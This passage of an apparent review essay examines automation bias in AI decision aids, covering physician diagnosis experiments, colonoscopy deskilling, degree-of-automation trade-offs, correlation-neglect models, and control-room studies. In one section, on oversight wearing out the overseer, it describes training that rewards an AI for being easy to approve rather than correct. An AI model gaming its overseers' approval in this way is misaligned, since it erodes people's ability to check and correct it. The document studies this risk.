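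Checking advice saves work only if it is easier than solving the problem. In the simplest tank scenario, the AI identifies the nitrogen controller as the fault, and the operator can easily check this by looking at the valve setting and the flow. When several faults could produce the same readings, the operator has to rule out the alternatives, which amounts to doing the diagnosis again. The work grows quickly if faults can combine. Ten possible faults give 10 explanations if only one can occur at a time, but 55 if any two can occur together.

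Omission errors are harder still to catch, because the aid gives the operator no claim to check. To find a problem that the aid missed, an operator has to watch everything the aid watches, so the aid saves no effort. When the aid reports nothing, there may be no fault, or there may be one that its designers never modelled.

Advice on a complex task can still be easy to check. A diagnosis that took a lot of work to find can be easy to test if the remedy is reversible and the plant responds quickly.

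The evidence on complexity is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an AI more as its output became harder to verify. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites Heudel and colleagues, who found that over-reliance was most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure. But in the prescribing experiment, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected either kind of error, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The argument that people defer more when advice is harder to check is convincing, but whether it applies to a complex task probably depends on what makes the task complex. Each warning can be as easy to check in a long prescription as in a short one, whereas interacting faults in a plant make warnings harder to check.

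### Physicians with a failing aid

Physicians are the best-studied experts on this question. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians (a count that includes 18 final-year medical students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

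Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and they hope that people who have committed to a judgement will notice when the AI's answer conflicts with the evidence.

Physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Their unaided accuracy, measured from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI's advice, did not clearly fall (p = 0.444). From the second block onwards, physicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. They were still more accurate than the AI alone, so they caught some of its errors.

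In the last block, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, which Schlicker and colleagues intended as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. The mismatch could have made the task harder, and they say they can't fully separate its effect from that of the bad advice. However, the physicians who judged first faced the same mismatch before they saw the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy held up, so the bad advice is the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

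Judging each sound before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last block, physicians who judged first were 52% accurate, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups' results changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but a t-test on the averages for the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09, so it isn't clear that judging first did harm. The AI was wrong about every sound in that block, so whenever physicians who judged first changed their answer to match the AI's, they gave up a correct one.

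*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Judging first may therefore reduce deference in some settings, but it is too unreliable to be the main protection against a failing aid.

Few physicians realised that the AI was getting worse. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

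The experiment provides better evidence about commission errors than about omission errors, because seven of the AI's ten errors in the first three blocks were false alarms and only three were missed abnormalities.

### Training did not prevent the problem

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

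Across all six cases, physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

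But nobody in this trial worked without the AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the missing benefit of right advice, and the trial can't separate the two. Over-reliance was still common after 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

Other medical studies also found lower accuracy when the advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI support than with none. Correct support reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which must refer to the odds unless participants were almost always wrong without support. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.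 The aid may not have caused all of that gap, since the cases it got wrong may also have been harder for clinicians.

People's impressions are a poor guide to whether advice has misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, they felt more confident and less burdened, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

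### Rejecting right advice also costs successes

The physicians in the heart-sound study, who over-relied on the AI once it deteriorated, had under-relied on it earlier. In the first block they averaged 81%, while copying every AI answer would have scored 90%. Since the AI made only one error in that block, they must have overruled it on at least roughly a tenth of the sounds it got right.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which a language model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who used conventional resources, but giving doctors access to the model raised their score by only 2 points. According to the article, physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impression, and experience may make them more resistant. They also tend to accept wrong suggestions that match what they already believe, so relying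 on their existing beliefs can cause both errors.

Whether rejecting right advice or accepting wrong advice lowers success more depends on how often the aid is right. In the earlier model of advice, if an operator succeeds 70% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 90% of the time, accepting 80% of right advice instead of 90% lowers their success rate by 2.7 percentage points. Their acceptance of wrong advice would have to rise by about 39 points to cause the same loss. With an aid that is right only half the time, a rise of about 4 points would match the loss from the same drop in acceptance of right advice.

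Making operators more sceptical of all advice raises their success rate when the aid is poor and lowers it when the aid is good. But success rates count all failures equally. If following wrong advice can destroy a reactor, while ignoring right advice leads to a safe but expensive shutdown, operators should be more sceptical than success rates alone would justify.

### What carries over to control rooms

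The medical results give several reasons to worry about control rooms. Expertise, training in AI and a rule that they had to think first all failed to protect physicians from wrong advice. Most physicians also did not notice a steep decline in reliability over 40 cases. Operators may find such a decline even harder to notice, because serious faults are rare. An aid whose reliability has fallen to 60% still has a 22% chance of being right about three events in a row, compared with 73% for an aid that is right 90% of the time, so an operator who sees three events a year would learn very little about which one they have.

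According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions could occur together in a control room, for example when an operator with a usually reliable aid faces an alarm flood late in a night shift.

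The biggest difference is that operators get feedback. A plant responds to what they do, whereas the heart sounds gave physicians no sign of whether their answers were right. If the pressure keeps falling after an operator follows the advice, something is wrong with the advice or with how the operator carried it out. This should make commission errors easier to correct than in the heart-sound study. But the feedback is weakest in the hardest situations. In the formaldehyde experiment's reactor scenario, the original fault remained even if the participant did everything right, so a lack of improvement didn't mean the advice was wrong.

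The tasks also differ. The physicians had no access to the patient, while operators can check other instruments and so have more ways to detect bad advice, if they have time.

Applying the physicians' 23-point fall in accuracy to operators would also be a mistake. Wrong advice can only lower the success rate by turning a would-be success into a failure, so its effect depends on how often operators would succeed alone. Suppose operators follow half of the wrong advice they get. On a task they handle correctly 80% of the time alone, wrong advice lowers their probability of success by 40 percentage points. On a task they handle correctly 40% of the time, it lowers it by 20. Wrong advice is probably more common on hard tasks, but each instance may lower the success rate by less.

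### A false intelligence report

Wrong advice can also reach people who have no chance to check it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on an incident in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, in which an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which recounts CNN's reporting, American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials determined that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air by then, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely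 false" and "almost started a war".

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. The public doesn't know how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing what the analyst could have checked but didn't.

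Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers were failing to question their sources long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

If the reporting is right, the people planning the operation worked from a finished intelligence report, not the chatbot's answer. It is unclear whether they knew that an AI had contributed. Something similar could happen in a plant if one shift passes a diagnosis to the next without mentioning that it came from the aid. The new shift would treat it as a colleague's conclusion and might not check it.

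### Does using an aid wear away skill?

The experiments so far lasted an hour or two. Over months, an aid could also affect how well operators perform without it, which matters because they have to rely on their own skill when the advice is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

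That is a large drop for three months, and AI may not be the whole explanation. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal pattern could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill among 13 endoscopists followed through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

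| Colonoscopies without AI | Detection before AI | Detection after exposure to AI | When the later colonoscopies took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 22.4% | while they used AI on other patients |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 27.2% | after the AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 36.3% | after the AI was gone |

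(The Norwegian figures are the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates for the two countries aren't directly comparable.)

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing could explain the disagreement. People who have AI for some patients may look less carefully at the others, then become careful again once the AI is gone for good. The researchers cite an earlier finding that endoscopists' eyes travel less across the screen when they have the AI. If this is right, the Polish doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost their skill. That would not help an operator whose aid suddenly fails, because the habit would still be in place.

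The Norwegian trial isn't strong evidence that doctors keep their skill after using AI, either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also didn't improve these doctors' detection rate while they had it, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, with detection rising to 39.5% while they had the AI, but they were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

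Endoscopists practise their skill on every patient, but control room operators rarely diagnose a serious fault, even without an aid. An aid used only in emergencies therefore can't take away much of their practice, but one that handles everyday diagnosis could take away most of it.

### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own while a person supervises and approves. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them. People get tired of approving and stop reading closely.

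Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI training, which often relies on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training can reward the AI for being easy to approve instead of being right, which makes supervision even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than following a plan as it unfolds, and AI is changing too fast for people to adjust. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but don't think these would solve the problem, because a supervisor still has to engage with an explanation, and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust.

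The first half of the argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own fading attention and on a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether someone has become worse at catching a faulty diagnosis. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes the risks of workplace agents and finds that 17% of its scenarios involve workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Because these scenarios describe what could go wrong, the 17% figure doesn't measure how often workers actually stop checking.

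The training loop couldn't have affected the formaldehyde aid, because its learning program wasn't rewarded for operators' approval. Designers could train a future version that way by using the existing button for accepting advice as the signal. But a press would only record that someone had accepted the advice, not that they had checked it.

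## Does more automation or a stronger AI give better results?

One response to wrong advice is to build a more advanced aid, which can mean one that does more of the operator's work or one whose advice is right more often. These two changes have different effects. The AI in the formaldehyde experiment did more of the operator's work than coloured alarms do, but nobody measured how often its advice was right.

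### When the aid does more of the work

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, kept the aid's diagnoses the same and varied only how much it did with them. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Valves could leak, block or stick open, and sensors could fail. For each fault, participants had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair.

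The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each of four groups. The first group had no aid, the second got a diagnosis, and the third got a diagnosis and a list of actions. The fourth had an aid that carried out the whole response once the participant approved it.

Participants worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one more. Participants knew the aid could fail, and the researchers had told them to check its diagnoses.

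| What the aid did | Time to order the right repair | Time oxygen was out of range | People who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed and acted after approval | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

With any of the aids, people's first repair order was right nearly 100% of the time, compared with 91% for the group without an aid. Adding recommended actions to the diagnosis made almost no difference. The extra benefit came from an aid that also carried out actions, which most decision support doesn't do.

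When an aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it, while 13 of the 14 people without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The most automated aid did not mislead more people than the others. Checking the readings didn't reliably protect people, because 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the people who caught the error, so they seem not to have taken in what they saw.

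Manzey and colleagues also found that people with an aid made 97.6% of the necessary checks on the simplest faults but 91.1% on the most complex ones. The drop was larger with the most automated aid. People using that aid still opened the readings, but they tended to skip the small test interventions that would have distinguished two similar faults.

The aids raised correct first repairs by about 9 percentage points when they were right and lowered them by about 36 when they were wrong. The gain and loss would balance if the aids misdiagnosed about one fault in five. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single wrong diagnosis and assumes people wouldn't become more careful after seeing the aid fail. In a second experiment by the same researchers, failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did.

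In the last block, without the aids, the first two aid groups kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start, while the group whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. The researchers call this evidence weak, but two hours is also a short time to lose a skill.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch in 2014, found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), who summarise the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

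The 2014 team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With three systems there are three pairs, so two in the same order and one reversed give (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A value of +1 means that more automation always gave a higher result, and −1 means that it always gave a lower one.

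| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared aids that only analyse information with aids that also choose an action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team thinks people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, so they are readier to take over. AI decision support usually chooses an action as well, so it may carry the same risk.

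However, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four didn't test how people coped with a breakdown. Both came from the same group, and one was the space capsule experiment, where the evidence for this effect was weak. It still scored −0.82 because the team ranked results only by whether differences were statistically significant, so a barely significant difference counted as much as a huge one.

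"Breakdown" here also means that the automation stopped and people had to do the work themselves. The team counted wrong advice under situation awareness. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots in icing conditions. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right and hurt when they were wrong, but wrong advice did more harm when it came from the aid that recommended a response. The space capsule experiment found no such difference, so it remains uncertain whether recommendations mislead people more than diagnoses do.

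### Nuclear crews did not show the trade-off

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews in a simulator that reproduces a whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear.

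Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems are qualitatively different, so data from simple tasks can't predict performance in complex ones. They prefer to study complex work directly and draw design principles from it.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with the crews was not a proper test. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. In the "failure" condition, a valve failed to close, but the procedure system kept working and could easily have helped crews deal with the broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real effect.

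Wickens and colleagues also object convincingly to the measure of situation awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were. A well-trained operator could answer that without knowing the current readings. Crews' own ratings of how far the automation left them "out of the loop" did fit the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether the effect applies to complex work.

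That conclusion is right for automation that fails. But operators also need to know what happens when the plant fails and the aid keeps working, and the nuclear experiment is more relevant to that question than most of the laboratory ones. It found no evidence that more automation made crews worse at handling a plant fault, although it was too small to rule this out. The student experiments show clearly that people can come to depend on an aid within hours, but not how strongly such dependence affects crews with years of training, a team around them and a plant they know.

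Other tests don't settle the dispute. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control environment and found that workload fell as automation rose, even during disruptions. Performance varied least from person to person when automation was highest, though a middle level also gave much of the benefit. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested two aids together in simulated air traffic control. The less automated aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. Having both could help when only the more automated aid failed, but people seemed to rely too much on the highlighting and did worse when both failed. A plant that runs coloured alarms and an AI on the same sensors could have this problem, because one bad sensor could mislead both.

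According to catlab's *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), language models can do everything from gathering information to specifying an action, on any subject, for people with no training. Earlier research covered people trained on one bounded task. An operator who consults a chatbot about an unfamiliar fault falls between these two cases.

### Agreement means less when errors are shared

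The other way to improve an aid is to make its advice correct more often. In the earlier model of advice, higher reliability always helped as long as operators accepted correct advice at least as often as wrong advice. But that model left out how operators combine advice with what they already know.

The value of an AI to an operator depends on what it adds. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write this as

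v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

v(H) is how much the person's own information can improve a decision, and v(A, H) is how much that information and the AI's can improve it together. An excellent AI that only repeats what the person knows has a value of zero. An AI can also be worth more to a person than it is alone. In the researchers' example, treating a rare disease requires strong evidence, which the doctor and the AI have only when they combine their information.

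The operator also has to combine the information correctly. Suppose a gauge gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a leak, and a colleague's report gives odds of 3 to 1 against one. Together these give odds of 3 to 2 against a leak. An AI that sees only the gauge then reports that a leak is likely, at 2 to 1, which adds no information. An operator who treats this as new evidence counts the gauge twice and wrongly gets odds of 4 to 3 in favour of a leak, even though the AI made no mistake. Researchers call this error correlation neglect.

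Agreement between an operator and an AI is also less reassuring when they share evidence. In another invented example, each correctly identifies the cause of 80% of events that have two possible causes. Their errors could be independent, or they could have half their errors in common. In the second case, a faulty gauge misleads both in 10% of events, and in the rest each is independently wrong one time in nine.

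| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| Half shared | 71% | 11% | 18% | 86% |
| All shared | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

An operator who assumes the AI's errors are independent of their own would be 94% confident whenever it agreed, and might then stop checking. If checking a separate instrument catches three-quarters of the operator's errors, an operator without an AI who always checks is right 95% of the time. One who checks only when the AI disagrees is right 92% of the time if errors are independent, 87% if half are shared and 80% if all are. Saving time might be worth a loss of three points during an alarm flood, but a loss of eight or fifteen points is much harder to justify.

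### Can a stronger AI make people less accurate?

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out when double-counting does harm. Zewe (2026) covered the study in a November article for MIT News, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

In their model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who neglects the overlap adds the AI's evidence to their own, multiplied by their trust in the AI, β. Their accuracy is then Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and

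r = (τ_H + β·τ_A) / √(2·(τ_H + β²·τ_A + 2·β·λ·τ_A))

τ_H is the strength of the person's evidence, and τ_A is the strength of the AI's. The last term under the square root is the penalty for double-counting. Without the AI, r is √(τ_H / 2).

The AI can lower a person's accuracy only if it is weaker than the person and the overlap, λ, is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust (β = 1), that means the person must already have more than half of the AI's clues. For a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, with full trust and an overlap of 0.9, an AI that is right 55% of the time lowers accuracy to 75.8%, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers it to 75.1%. A stronger AI can therefore do more harm, but in this example the harm never exceeds one percentage point, and it disappears once the AI is right about 74% of the time. In the model, the person with the AI always does at least as well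 as the weaker of the two, whereas WebWire's copy of the press release describes the team as doing "worse than either would on their own".

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to 2,199 answers from an existing experiment. Online workers had answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both 2024 models. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI.

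There was no sign of harm from double-counting. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and people gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that weight, the model predicts harm only if overlap exceeds 0.86. Rejecting good advice was the bigger problem. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it about 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. The same kind of rule lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points, probably because the rule, unlike people, couldn't judge the weaker AI's reasoning.

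Overlap in these data ranged from about 0.20 for maths to nearly zero for moral reasoning. It could be much higher in a control room, where the operator and the AI often read the same instruments, but nobody seems to have measured it for plant operators. The formaldehyde AI's initial mistake at medium complexity is a likely example of overlap, because the readings that misled it could have misled an operator too.

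### Mixed groups can cancel each other's errors

Combining people and AI works very well when they make different errors. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which medical professionals and five AI models made over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. The researchers simulated groups by combining these diagnoses. Groups of AI models beat 85% of the human diagnosticians, but people often knew the answer when the AI failed, and groups with both people and AI were the most accurate.

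The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. One likely reason is that independent errors then rarely coincide. In the example above, the operator and the AI agreed on the wrong cause in 4% of events. If there were ten equally plausible wrong causes instead of one, they would agree on a wrong cause in only 0.4% of events, and when they agreed, they would be right more than 99% of the time. Plants may benefit from this because many faults are possible, unless a bad sensor misleads both the operator and the AI in the same way.

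These results don't contradict the evidence that operators with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. The groups existed only in the analysis, so nobody could be swayed by the AI or ignore it. The study shows how much better the combined information can be, but a single operator who reads the AI's advice during an emergency may benefit much less.

### Should the AI act alone?

In the data that Kong and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while people using it were right 85.1% of the time. The pooled experiments also showed negative synergy on average. Amin and colleagues argue that, in their model, the AI alone will eventually do better if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. If an operator's involvement lowers the chance of success, one can fairly ask why the operator should decide.

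The earlier model of advice gives a direct test. Suppose the AI could carry out its own advice as well as an operator could, so that alone it succeeds with probability r. Letting the operator decide changes the probability of success by

(1 − r)·(1 − b)·h − r·(1 − a)·(1 − h)

The first term is the failures the operator prevents by rejecting wrong advice and solving the problem. The second is the successes the operator loses by rejecting right advice and then failing. In the invented medium task, the AI was right 95% of the time and operators with the AI succeeded 91% of the time, so the AI alone would do better. It would also do better in the invented hard task, where it was right 50% of the time and operators with it succeeded 40% of the time. Those operators accepted wrong advice more often than right advice, so their decisions lowered the success rate.

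The argument is good when faults are familiar, engineers have tested the AI on a representative set of them, and the response is quick and safe to reverse. In those conditions, an operator's approval mostly adds delay. Plants already let some actions proceed without approval. In the reactor leak described earlier, safety systems start automatically.

Leaving the AI in charge fails when it meets a fault outside its model. Suppose the AI is right about only 10% of such faults, while operators still succeed 70% of the time alone and accept advice as they did in the medium task. The AI alone would succeed 10% of the time, and operators with the AI about 41%. If all other events resemble the medium task, keeping the operator in charge gives more successes overall once about one event in nine is outside the model. If failures in those events do ten times as much harm as other failures, that threshold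 falls to about one in eighty. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI with the better average record can still be the wrong one to leave in charge.

Real plants rarely have the data for this test. Kong and colleagues could compare GPT-4o with people because every question had a known answer. They left out cases where the AI didn't commit to an answer, but in a plant somebody still has to act in those cases. Serious faults are also too rare to give a reliable estimate of r.

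Operators have evidence that the AI lacks, such as a call from a field worker or the knowledge that somebody serviced a valve that morning. The formaldehyde AI also couldn't phone the supervisor in the reactor scenario. Giving the AI access to maintenance records and a telephone would weaken this objection, but it would still need a person to repair the valve.

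## Do the findings hold for professional operators?

Whether operators should keep the final say depends on how well professionals use advice, but most of the evidence so far comes from students. Experiments with professionals support two of the earlier findings, that aids can make people faster or reduce their errors and that wrong advice can mislead them. But no experiment seems to have given professional operators an AI aid at several levels of complexity and counted how often they succeeded, so it is unknown whether the formaldehyde pattern holds for them.

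### How few studies involve operators

For *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) searched four databases for research on how operators interact with AI decision support. They found 81 relevant studies, 43 of them from 2015 or later. They analysed 25 of the recent ones in depth, choosing those on situation awareness, trust or explainability (whether people can understand the reasons for the AI's advice). Only 11 of the 25 involved users in assessing the system. Four of the 25 were about nuclear power, four about electric power and one about air traffic control.

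Probably fewer than 11 of the studies tested professionals, because users don't have to be operators. The 25 studies include two analyses of the formaldehyde experiment, whose participants were mostly students. Mancuso and colleagues also didn't count how many studies measured success. The measures they describe are mainly questionnaires, interviews, eye tracking and physiological signals. Their selection could have missed studies that measured success but discussed none of their three themes, so the review shows that studies measuring success are rare, but not exactly how rare.

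A review of a narrower question, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), shows a similar gap. It covers 17 experiments on whether people do better when an automated system shows its reasoning. Nine were military, two were from civil aviation, one was nuclear, and none was about power grids.

### Nuclear plants

The best figures from licensed nuclear operators are for computer-based procedures, which don't diagnose anything. In *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, Converse (1995) tested a system that displayed each step, tracked the operators' place in several procedures at once, and monitored selected readings. Eight pairs of licensed operators used it to run a scaled-down reactor facility at a university. In each pair, one operator worked the controls while a more senior operator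 sat beside them with the procedures.

The pairs first changed the reactor's power, a routine task. They then handled two simulated accidents, a small loss of coolant and a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Each pair used paper procedures in one accident and the computer in the other.

In the routine task, the computer made no difference to speed or errors. In the accidents, the pairs made about half as many errors with it, although the difference was significant only for the loss of coolant. But they took longer to start responding, an average of 297 seconds compared with 209 with paper. Their workload ratings showed no consistent difference.

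Converse argues that errors usually matter more than a slower start. That is reasonable for many accidents, but the benefit is hard to judge because Converse counted any departure from the shortest correct sequence of actions as an error. Several operators said the computer didn't let them skip ahead to preview later steps, which they could easily do on paper. If previewing led them off the sequence, it counted as an error even when it did no harm. The experiment also had only 16 accident runs, and Converse didn't report how many ended safely.

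Still, these results contrast with the formaldehyde experiment, where success in the reactor scenario appeared to fall when procedures moved from paper to screen. The licensed pairs benefited from the computer, though only in accidents, despite having just two hours of training on it and paper procedures based on those of their own plant. The tools also differed, since Converse's system did more than display the steps. So paper isn't always better when a task gets hard, and the quality of the on-screen system may explain much of the difference.

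There is much less evidence on fault diagnosis. The prototype Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) aims to detect faults earlier than ordinary control-room displays do. It recommends ways to limit a fault's effects and return the plant to its earlier state, then guides the operator through them with on-screen procedures. *Computerized Operator Support System Phase II Development* reports that operators who saw a demonstration liked the system and suggested extra features. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* describes a later assessment with two licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. Two crews are enough to find problems with the design, but far too few to estimate a success rate.

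Abbas and colleagues summarise a larger experiment in which 32 graduate students used an aid that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators and had to pass qualification tests before taking part. They made fewer wrong decisions with the aid and reported a lower workload. This is encouraging, but new operators have little experience to help them judge the aid's advice. The licensed crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment had that experience, but their automation carried out procedures rather than diagnosing faults.

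### Power grids

A grid is congested when a line has to carry more power than it safely can. If the line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. Operators can prevent this by changing how the lines are connected or by asking power stations to change their output.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an aid that can help with the first of these remedies. A program monitors the live grid for overloaded lines and unexpected failures. An AI agent, originally trained to run a grid without people, suggests several changes to the grid's connections. The operator compares them and confirms one, and the display then shows the new state of the grid. The agent produces its suggestions in less than three seconds, which is fast enough for a control room, but the demonstration doesn't show that operators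 make better choices with the suggestions than without them.

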